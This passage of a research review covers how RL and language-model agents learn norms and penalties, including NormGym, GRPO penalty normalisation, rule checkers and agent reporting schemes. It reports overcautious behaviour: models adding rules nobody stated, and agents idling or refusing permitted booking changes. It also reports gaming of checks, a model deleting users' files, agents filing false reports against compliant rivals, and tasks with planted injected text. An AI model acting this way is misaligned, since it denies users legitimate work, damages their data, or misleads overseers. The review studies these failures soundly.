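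In the other test, a car must avoid collisions and can rescue trapped grandmothers by driving through their positions. The hand-written reward gave 400 points per rescue and 20 for each step without a lane change. The agent trained on it rescued many grandmothers but also collided often. The agent trained on the language model's ratings rescued fewer grandmothers but drove better. Ratings from the consequentialist perspective alone favoured inaction, so the car stayed in its lane and rescued fewer people. Combining five perspectives may even out such tendencies, but one model produces all five, so they probably share its blind spots.

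*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) suggests that language models overpredict punishment. It compares six models with people on 450 scenarios in which somebody breaks a norm. The models often predicted that onlookers would punish or shame the offender when people expected the onlookers to do nothing. The mismatch grew when the onlookers were less close to the offender. An agent trained on such predictions would receive penalties for lapses that most people let pass.

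*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results for simple cases. The best of five models, GPT-4o, answered 98.75 per cent of questions correctly when situations were described in text and 92.5 per cent when they were shown in pictures. But the test covers only five norms, and the models did worse on metanorms, which govern how people should respond when somebody breaks a norm. A designer who wants a model to assign penalties relies on its ability to reason about metanorms.

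Training a language model on its own moral judgements can make them more consistent without making them better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model argued about moral dilemmas from an assigned ethical framework, compared its arguments in pairs and was rewarded for the ones it rated higher. A designer who trusts a model because its answers are consistent could therefore repeatedly penalise the wrong behaviour.

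### Inferring a ban from a shortcut nobody takes

People also reveal norms through what they avoid. If experts pass up a rewarding shortcut, something about it is probably forbidden. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning algorithms use this idea. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the learner knows the task reward and watches experts maximise it while obeying a hidden constraint. The learner must then infer the constraint.

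Suppose the learner watches a gardener walk around the garden for a return of 2. Crossing by the front gate would have returned 6, and crossing by the side gate 4. If the gardener cares only about this reward, each of the shorter routes must contain a forbidden square. The front gate, the side gate and the two flower beds could each be forbidden or allowed, which gives 16 possible sets of forbidden squares. Thirteen of these sets explain the detour. Twelve include at least one flower bed, which is enough because both routes cross both beds, and the other consists of just the two gates.

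Watching the same walk a hundred more times would leave all 13. Watching the gardener do other jobs narrows them down.

| What the gardener does | What the learner infers | Sets left |
|---|---|---|
| Walks around to the goal | Each shorter route is blocked somewhere | 13 |
| Collects a parcel at the front gate | The front gate is allowed | 6 |
| Repairs the side gate | The side gate is allowed | 3 |
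| Takes a detour to a tap when the short way crosses only the first bed | The first bed is forbidden | 2 |
| Takes a detour to a bench when the short way crosses only the second bed | The second bed is forbidden | 1 |

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which applies the idea to robot safety, describes an algorithm with two alternating steps:

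1. Find the constraint c that best separates the learner's behaviour from the experts', by making J(learner, c) − J(expert, c) as large as possible. J(π, c) is the total of c that policy π runs up.
2. Train the learner to earn as much task reward as it can without running up more of c than the experts do.

At first the learner crosses by the front gate. If step 1 attributes the expert's detour only to that gate, the learner moves to the side gate, and step 1 has to find a new explanation. Eventually the learner goes around the garden like the expert, and there is no shortcut left to explain. With one task, the algorithm can stop at any of the 13 sets. In the version for several tasks, each task has its own reward and experts, but all share one constraint, which has to explain every detour at once.

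A hard constraint has no magnitude, but a similar argument can put limits on a penalty. The gardener gives up 4 points by going around, so the gardener's penalty for crossing must be at least 4. If the gardener crosses on a day when the detour takes 20 steps, the penalty can't be more than 16. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, mention earlier work of this kind, which takes a given set of norms and finds the weights that best fit observed behaviour, but was feasible only in small environments.

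### When experts have other reasons

Inferring constraints this way depends on knowing what the experts want. Perhaps the gardener walks around because the view is better, and crossing is acceptable. A learner that assumes everyone is in a hurry would wrongly infer that crossing is banned. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) tries to avoid this mistake by grouping demonstrations with similar preferences. It estimates a separate reward for each group, along with constraints that all the groups share. If people in a hurry cross the garden and people who like the view don't, the method can attribute the detour to preference rather than a ban. It can't make this comparison if every demonstrator likes the view.

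Practising can also be dangerous, because a learner that doesn't know the constraint may violate it. Some methods learn from recordings instead, but the recordings have to include behaviour that may break the constraint. Zhang and colleagues use only safe demonstrations. Their method uses these to learn how the robot moves, then generates nearby paths that would have earned more reward. It treats those paths as evidence of a constraint because the experts didn't take them.

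The method also looks for places where the experts seem to be held back by a limit. If a driver could earn more by going faster but stays at exactly 50 km/h, there is probably a speed limit of 50. In simulated robot tasks, it led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that work from recordings, and it needed less data. But it still relies on the experts being close to optimal, because an expert who fails to notice a good route looks the same in the data as one who knows the route is forbidden.

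Scheutz and Little go further and have their agent treat every action it hasn't seen as forbidden, unless told otherwise. If it has seen only one action in a situation, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it may choose among them. They tested the agent in a simulated supermarket, where it learned quickly and broke no norms. But if every shopper it had watched turned left at the entrance, for example, it would treat turning right as forbidden. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the experts never took may only have been a poor choice.

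Their agent can also look for what different demonstrations have in common. Shoppers take different routes, but all of them pick up a basket and later pay. From this, the agent derives the rule that it must have a basket at some point and pay later, whichever route it takes. This is the kind of temporal norm that restraining bolts enforce, and it transfers to a new supermarket far better than a list of permitted turns.

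### NormGym: learning from sanctions

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a newcomer can learn a group's norms, partly by seeing what earns a reprimand. A new care home worker learns how residents queue for snacks and who may change the television channel in the same way. In the test, the newcomer enters a grid world such as a café, where six to ten agents, including the newcomer, must each reach a place and then leave. One hidden norm applies to them all. Agents can break it, but a red cross then marks the offender for one step. The norms are arbitrary so that a language model can't know them from its training data.

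| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Never move three turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | No more than one agent in a marked zone |

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and keeps a written guess about the norm. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, because otherwise there might be no sanctions to observe. The newcomer then takes its final guess into six new episodes, three in the café and three in a layout it hasn't seen, such as a library. The shortest route in each of these episodes breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without breaking the norm.

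| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Opus 5 achieved 95.7 per cent task success in the café, so most of its failures were norm violations. The human figure takes the best of about four participants per norm and covers only half of the norms, so it is evidence that the tests can be solved but not a measure of how well people usually do. Opus 5's score dropped only slightly in the unseen layouts, probably because a rule stated in words, such as "leave by the left door", applies in a library as well as in a café.

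The language models learned mainly from their own violations. Their guesses improved less after they saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw agents behave acceptably. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this guess for 56 steps, while other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule and were never sanctioned. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own violations.

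The models also added rules. Li and colleagues had a language model sort the rules in Opus 5's final guesses, and it classed 43 per cent as neither stated nor implied by the true norm. For one queueing norm, Opus 5's guess described the queue correctly but also included a rule to stay out of areas that were open to everyone.

In a further experiment, the team trained a small language model to predict whether another agent's move would be penalised. Its accuracy on new norms from the families it had trained on rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But it still had no joint successes as a newcomer in the full game. Training it to also choose permitted moves raised joint success to 13.7 per cent.

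### Copying the wrong habit

A sanction usually doesn't come with an explanation. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with a group of language models that discuss exam questions. The group has a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol in every message, and answers "No response." to a newcomer that breaks it. Individual members also have harmless habits that nobody enforces. Most newcomers copied these habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy the habits most.

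The team then limited messages to 200 words and gave some members habits such as writing a sonnet before every answer, so that copying a habit would use up space needed for the answer. Psychologists have found that children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the language models kept copying and ran out of space. With the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell by more than half.

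Li and colleagues got a better result from a similar test. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. Several differences between the tests could explain this. In NormGym, a red cross appears immediately after the offending move, while "No response." applies to a whole message. Li and colleagues' test was also easier because they chose norms the model had already mastered.

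### Penalties that teach an agent to wait

As a comparison for the language models, Li and colleagues used DQN to train a separate ordinary reinforcement learning agent for each norm, for a million steps in the café. An agent earns 10 points for each of its two goals. It loses 0.1 per step, 5 for causing a collision and 20 for breaking the norm. The team tried two kinds of neural network, an MLP that treats the map as a plain list of numbers and a CNN that uses its spatial layout. They also trained the agents again without the penalties.

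| Agent and layout | Task success, no penalties | Task success, penalties | Joint success, no penalties | Joint success, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, café | 100.0% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| MLP, unseen layouts | 23.7% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| CNN, café | 98.3% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| CNN, unseen layouts | 34.3% | 11.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

For the MLP agents in the café, the penalties nearly eliminated task success and produced two more joint successes in 150 episodes. Li and colleagues suggest that waiting may explain this. In the café, both kinds of agent waited on about 55 per cent of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing else. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm penalty, because the runs without it also had no collision penalty.

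On paper, the norm penalty is not too large for the task. Ignoring discounting, an agent that obeys the norm and finishes in 30 steps gets 20 − 3 = 17 points. If it breaks the norm once on the way, it gets −3, and if it breaks it twice, −23. An agent that waits through a whole 100-step test gets −10. Obeying is therefore best, and even finishing with one violation is better than waiting. But an untrained agent moves at random and may break the norm many times in an episode, so it can greatly improve its score by standing still. Knox and colleagues described the same problem for a driving agent with a realistic crash penalty.

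Some of the norms were also impossible for these agents to follow reliably. To obey "never move three turns in a row", an agent must know whether it moved on each of the last two turns, but its input includes only the last move. The penalty therefore seems random, like the penalty for missing the market when the merchant has no record of its visit. The agents trained with penalties never reached a goal in the café on the procedure and coordination norms. Nearly all their joint successes came from access norms, which depend only on the square the agent enters.

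The team also tried keeping the penalties while giving the agents 6 points for each move towards the goal and taking away 6 for each move away. Task success in the café rose to 39.0 per cent for the MLP and 54.7 per cent for the CNN. Joint success hardly changed for the MLP, at 8.7 per cent, and fell to 7.3 per cent for the CNN. The extra points got the agents moving again but didn't teach them the norm. Designers can also write rules against doing nothing, as some do for language-model agents.

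### Which mistakes correct themselves

Suppose a community forbids stepping on a patch of coloured tiles. A moral classifier probably won't flag "I step on the tiles." as wrong, because the norm is local. A learner trained on expert behaviour can detect that nobody takes the shortcut across the tiles, but it may also ban a corridor that everyone avoided because the floor was wet. A learner that relies on sanctions can learn the norm only if somebody is sanctioned for stepping on the tiles. If that person was also pushing past a queue at the time, the learner may attribute the sanction to the pushing instead.

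A mistaken ban is harder to discover than a missing penalty. An agent with a missing penalty keeps stepping on the tiles, so the gap usually comes to light if somebody is there to object. But an agent that never enters the corridor never finds out that it was allowed to. The only evidence against the ban is other people walking through the corridor without consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol had such evidence 173 times and didn't use it. Designers who learn penalties from experts or from a harsh moral judge should therefore check the resulting bans against ordinary behaviour, and lift the penalty from anything people routinely do without anyone minding.

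Sanctions also show only what a community punishes, not whether it should. Several of NormGym's allocation norms assign doors or seats by social group, and one allows only members of the same group in a zone together. These groups are just shirt colours, but an agent that learned its penalties from sanctions alone would learn real segregation the same way it learns a rule about queueing.

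## Language-model agents: penalties attached by a rule checker

Language models run commands on computers, answer support tickets and make phone calls on people's behalf. Developers usually reward them for finishing the task during training, so an agent that settles a billing dispute gets the same reward whether or not it skips the bank's identity check. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) adds a penalty for breaking such rules, using a program to check each action, much as Neufeld's theorem prover did for Pac-Man. But the usual way of training language models changes when a penalty has an effect and how strong that effect is.

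### Learning from groups of attempts

Many developers train language-model agents with group-relative methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward. Training then makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

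If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. For G attempts that each succeed with probability p, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the chance of such a group as

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

With four attempts per group and a 10 per cent success rate, about 66 per cent of groups give no signal. In a hard set of mathematics problems, one small model failed every attempt at 82.9 per cent of the problems.

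Suppose an agent tries four times to repair a server and fails each time, and only the fourth attempt deletes a database.

| Attempt | Reward, no penalty | Advantage | Reward, penalty of 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |

The penalty lets the model learn from a group of attempts that would otherwise give no training signal. The advantages would be unchanged if all four attempts had succeeded, so the penalty still affects training after the agent has mastered the task.

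GRPO usually also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Here the standard deviation is 0.43, so the fourth attempt's advantage becomes −1.73. With a penalty of 100, the standard deviation is 100 times larger and the advantage is still −1.73. In a group like this, the advantage depends on how many attempts break the rule, not on the size of the penalty.

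| Attempts with one violation each | Advantage of a violating attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | −1.73 |
| 2 of 4 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 |

The penalty is therefore weakest when the violation is most common. This is a problem because agents trained only on outcomes may break a rule in nearly every attempt. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) notes the extreme case in its own reward, where a fixed penalty of 0.05 for each speaking turn applies to every attempt in a group, so it cancels out and doesn't discourage speaking.

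### Penalising one action instead of the whole attempt

Suppose the first two attempts repair the server, but the first also deletes a database. With a penalty of p, the first attempt's advantage before division is 0.5 − 0.75p. If p is below two thirds, the advantage is positive, and training makes every step in that attempt more likely, including the deletion. If p is above two thirds, training discourages the deletion but also the steps that repaired the server. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which negative feedback on failed attempts suppresses the valid steps they contain.

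Li and Shi avoid this by using two signals. The outcome reward applies to the whole attempt. The other signal applies only to the tokens, or pieces of text, that make up a single action. It is −λ if the action breaks a rule, such as placing a call before completing a required check, and +β if the action does what a rule requires, such as completing the check. Li and Shi normalise the two signals separately before combining them.

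Dividing each signal by its own standard deviation and weighting both equally gives the deletion 1 − 1.73 = −0.73, while the other steps in the same attempt keep their +1. The designer no longer has to compare λ with the task reward, but still has to choose the ratio of λ to β and the weight of the rule signal.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) offers evidence that the choice of which behaviour to discourage in training matters. Its agents do banking, travel and office tasks that contain planted text meant to trick them into harmful actions. A checker compiled from a one-page written policy labels each tool call as allowed or forbidden. Yu trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own successful, compliant attempts over rejected ones, rather than subtracting points. The experiments varied how the rejected attempts were chosen.

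| Rejected attempts | Test runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% |
| Failures without a violation | 31.9% |
| Any failures, 55% of them with a violation | 20.2% |
| Attempts with a violation, cut off after the forbidden call | 10.3% |

Training against failed attempts that contained no violation did little to lower the violation rate, but the rate fell further as more of the rejected attempts contained a violation. Cutting the attempts off at the forbidden call also seemed to help. In one training run, 9.2 per cent of test runs had a violation with this cut, compared with 16.9 per cent with a cut at a random point. This result is less certain because the confidence interval for the difference just reaches zero.

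### Fewer destructive commands

Li and Shi first tested their method on made-up system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules required agents to verify a precondition before acting, to read something before changing it, and not to repeat a request that had just been refused. Agents trained on outcomes alone solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the added signal, nearly all episodes were free of violations and success stayed high, for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents took about as many actions as before.

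The more realistic test used TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into an isolated computer. The checker penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or a database. The figures are averages and standard deviations over five training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model.

| | With penalties | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
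| Share of tasks solved | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The drop in violations is large compared with the variation between runs, and the agent didn't achieve it by doing less. The claim that success was unaffected is weaker, because with five runs and this much variation, the data can't rule out that the penalties halved the success rate. Both agents also failed at about nine tasks in ten, so the test provides little evidence about an agent that could finish the job and might sometimes need to delete something to do so. Li and Shi acknowledge this limitation. Much stronger models are available for such a test. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model that solves 77.3 per cent of tasks in version 2.1 of the benchmark.

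Two destructive commands in every three episodes would still be far too many on a real computer. Yu keeps the checker running as a filter after training, as Neufeld did in Pac-Man. The checker intervened in 39.2 per cent of runs with the untrained model and 8.8 per cent with the trained one.

### How strong a penalty on a single step should be

When developers don't normalise the penalty separately, its size still matters. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises steps that only return the agent to something it has already observed. A penalty of a fortieth of the success reward helped, but a tenth made training unstable and a hundredth made no difference. *ToolSciVer* (2026) reports smoother training when the penalty depended on the type of mistake, such as a malformed request or a repeated error, than with one coarse penalty.

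Wang and colleagues penalise useless commands more heavily in successful attempts at a coding task than in failed ones. A language model judges each stage of the task, and a simple program penalises useless commands, such as running the same test repeatedly to get a higher rating from the judge. In a successful attempt, a step in an approved stage earns 1.5 points, and a useless command lowers this to −1. In a failed attempt, the same command lowers the step's reward only from −0.8 to −1. After 30 training steps, the model solved 56.0 per cent of a set of real software problems, compared with 49.4 per cent without the penalty on commands.

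They apply these step-level rewards only when all the attempts in a group fail or at least three quarters succeed. In between, the outcome reward alone provides enough signal. This restriction makes sense for a wasted command, which mainly slows the agent down. But if the agent deleted a database, whether it was penalised would depend on how many of the other attempts succeeded.

### Four design rules and the inaction trap

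Li and Shi draw four rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the outcome reward, so that the penalty is not the only thing driving the agent.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes tries the compliant action, and that it can't game the check.

The evidence most clearly supports keeping the outcome reward. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a program that checks proofs. One version's only training signal was a penalty for each step that Lean rejected. Its success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing. They call this the inaction trap. The NormGym agents that waited for whole episodes seem to have fallen into it too, even though they could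 earn points for reaching their goals.

When a credit for progress was added, one of the three proof-writing runs recovered and the other two stayed at zero. Three versions without a penalty did well in every run. But a rejected step is a normal part of searching for a proof, so this penalty discouraged something the agent needed to do. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against penalising honest mistakes than against relying on penalties to deter actions like deleting databases.

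An outcome reward doesn't always prevent the trap either. In a simulation of airline customer service, general rules such as "confirm before calling" made the agent stop taking risky actions within a few rounds of training, apparently with the outcome reward still in place. Rules taken from the airline's policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, didn't have this effect, but on average agents trained with them did no better than agents trained on outcomes alone.

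Li and Shi attribute the collapse to the general rules being unrelated to success. This is hard to reconcile with their main argument, which recommends penalties for exactly such rules, like the one about business hours. The collapse may depend more on how often the agent follows the rules during training. If most of its attempts to change a booking end in a penalty, it will learn to leave bookings alone.

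Yu's results fit this explanation. In another airline test, the agent changed no bookings in 60 simulated conversations after the same kind of preference training. It still passed 31.7 per cent of the tests, more than the untrained model's 21.7 per cent, presumably because some requests call for no change, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. In the travel tasks described above, success on requests that required a change fell from 64.3 per cent to zero in one training run, although overall success across the three kinds of task rose slightly.

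Li and Shi start training with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour. Without these and the credits, the agents no longer combined success with compliance in every run. A harder test shows why the demonstrations matter. An agent could write to a protected file only if it first read another file and requested access. If it skipped this, the computer reported success but did nothing. The untrained model never read the other file, even when its instructions stated the rule, so it never earned the credit, and its success rate stayed at zero under every reward scheme. After a single demonstration, the agent learned to succeed every time.

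Li and Shi also let the model judge its own actions, to test whether the check must be a fixed program. The model caught every violation, and 94 per cent of the actions it flagged were violations. Yet agents trained on its judgements committed 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task, while those trained with the rule checker committed 0.38. Li and Shi blame the model's false alarms. But the agents trained with the rule checker had unstable results. Their average success was 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give. Neither version included a credit, so this is weak evidence about how a model's judgements would work in the full method.

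### Duties to act

Some norms require action; for example, a phone agent may have to warn a customer before a payment falls due. Taken literally, the advice to penalise acts and never omissions would mean no penalty for failing to give that warning.

The reason behind the advice doesn't apply here. Li and Shi point out that an agent can escape a penalty for unproductive steps by taking no steps. But an agent that does nothing about the payment misses the deadline and is penalised. A penalty for neglecting a specific duty therefore discourages inaction, provided the duty has a clear trigger and a deadline. Some systems already use such penalties. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* subtracts 0.10 when an agent leaves a request pending that it could have answered.

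In group-relative training, a credit for doing a duty can amount to a penalty for neglecting it. Suppose one of four attempts includes the required warning. A credit of 1 gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, while a penalty of 1 gives 0, −1, −1 and −1. In both cases the advantages are 0.75 for the attempt with the warning and −0.25 for the others. The choice between credit and penalty matters when the agent can influence whether the duty arises, because a credit encourages it to create duties to fulfil, while a penalty encourages it to prevent them, as the care robot did by moving the call button.

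Deciding which action to penalise is harder, because no single action breaks the duty. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write rules for tool use in a temporal logic similar to the one behind restraining bolts. They note that nobody can judge a rule such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation" until the run ends, so they score the whole run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. That score doesn't identify where the model went wrong. A designer could instead penalise the action that closes a customer's case while a duty is still outstanding.

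On two types of procedure absent from training, their model's rule score rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and its share of correct answers from 7.7 to 46.2 per cent. The reward also included points for correct answers and for resembling a model solution, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement. One rule, which they used only for evaluation, required every name in an answer to appear in the agent's search results, so an agent could comply simply by refusing to answer.

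Duties are also harder to learn than bans. An agent that sometimes deletes databases usually also makes attempts in which it doesn't, so the algorithm can compare the two. But if no attempt includes the required warning, all of them receive the same penalty, which cancels out. This happened with the protected file, and it suggests that a designer who wants an agent to fulfil an unfamiliar duty should begin with a demonstration.

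### Rules that a program can check

Many norms can't be checked by looking at a single action. In the airline tests, the rules could determine whether a booking change was allowed, but not whether it was the change the customer wanted.

Even destructive commands can be hard to recognise. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI's coding model deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it had full access to their computers. The model tried to redirect a setting to a temporary folder and accidentally wiped the user's home folder. A checker that looks only for suspicious text could miss such a command, because the damage depends on which folder the setting points to when the command runs.

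OpenAI had earlier used a reward to address a related problem, in which a model undoes a user's edits. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward for not undoing them. A model that did nothing would also earn this reward, so the model needs a reward for doing the task too.

A checker can also forbid too much. Yu recommends running it over the untrained model's successful attempts before training and looking for actions that the user requested but the checker refuses. Of 71 successful attempts that the checker had flagged, 26 were flagged for an action the user had requested. For example, a rule against paying unknown recipients had blocked a payment the user asked for. Yu had already trained an agent with the faulty rules, and on new banking tasks it made only 2.2 permitted payments per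 100 runs, down from 24.4.

The learned behaviour carries over unevenly to other tasks. When Yu trained an agent only on the banking and travel tasks, the share of office runs with violations fell from 34.8 to 16.7 per cent, although the office tasks had their own rules. Most of the improvement came from two tools that the office and travel tasks share. For example, violations involving sending email disappeared, while those involving deleting files rose from 3.9 to 8.3 per cent of runs.

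The rules themselves may be easier to reuse. For one set of file tasks, Li and Shi replaced their hand-written rules with three general ones, based on whether a tool reads, changes, verifies or finishes something, and on the computer's error messages. The agent learned almost as quickly as it had with the hand-written rules. But their main experiments used rules chosen by hand, and all the experiments used stand-ins for the live phone calls that motivated the work.

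### Agents that report one another

Where no program can check a rule, a platform might ask its agents to report violations by others. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated this with language models that competed to market products, answer users' questions or catch fish from a shared lake. At first, the simulated platform removed any agent that was reported. Some agents filed false reports to get rid of compliant competitors. These included models that had been trained on bad advice and insecure code, but on nothing related to the reporting system. As a result, well-behaved agents in the marketing and question-answering simulations were removed nearly as fast as badly behaved ones.

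Checking reports before acting on them helped. Removing anyone whose report proved false was less dependable, because it also punished honest mistakes. The most consistent system tracked how reliable each agent's reports had been and reduced the agent's influence by a larger amount with each additional false report. It came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that designers have to expect agents to use an enforcement system strategically. Their simulations left out one obvious strategy, deceiving the language model that checks the reports.
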